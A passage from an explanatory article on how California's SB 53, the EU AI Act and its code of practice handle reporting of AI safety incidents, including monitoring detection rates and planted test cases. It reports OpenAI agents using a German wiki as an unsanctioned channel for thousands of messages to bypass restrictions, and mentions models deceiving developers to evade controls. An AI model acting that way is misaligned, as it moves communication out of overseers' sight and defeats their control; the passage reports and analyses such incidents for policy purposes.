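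Developers must report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days of discovering it, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The narrow definition includes a loss of control that causes death or injury, and a model deceiving its developer to get around controls in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. The Medicare breach injured nobody, so it probably would not have qualified unless it involved that kind of deception.

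The European Union's AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office without undue delay. Such incidents include deaths, serious harm to health or property, and serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. The Act mainly covers models that a company places on the European market, so it is less clear how it applies to a model that stays inside a laboratory.

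Companies can voluntarily sign the EU's code of practice to show that they comply with the AI Act. Signatories must report serious incidents within two to 15 days, depending on the harm, with a five-day deadline for serious cybersecurity breaches. They must also tell the AI Office how they use a model, including to develop or oversee other models. Neither the code nor California's SB 53 sets a minimum detection rate or requires companies to publish the share of planted test cases that reach a reviewer.

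Many incidents fall outside these categories. In one, OpenAI's agents used a German wiki as an unintended channel for thousands of messages. According to eSecurity Planet's *OpenAI Confirms AI Agents Used German Wiki to Bypass Restrictions*, OpenAI treated this as misalignment similar to behaviour it had already disclosed, rather than as a security breach. The company said there was no clear industry standard for reporting such behaviour and that it was developing its own disclosure framework.

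The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts* also points out that reporting duties begin only when a company knows about an incident. Under a 15-day rule, the seven months before Anthropic found its January incident would not have counted as a delay. A company that searches its transcripts thoroughly will therefore have more to report than one that barely looks, and may appear less safe. Requiring both to publish how much they search and how many planted cases they catch would make that comparison fairer.
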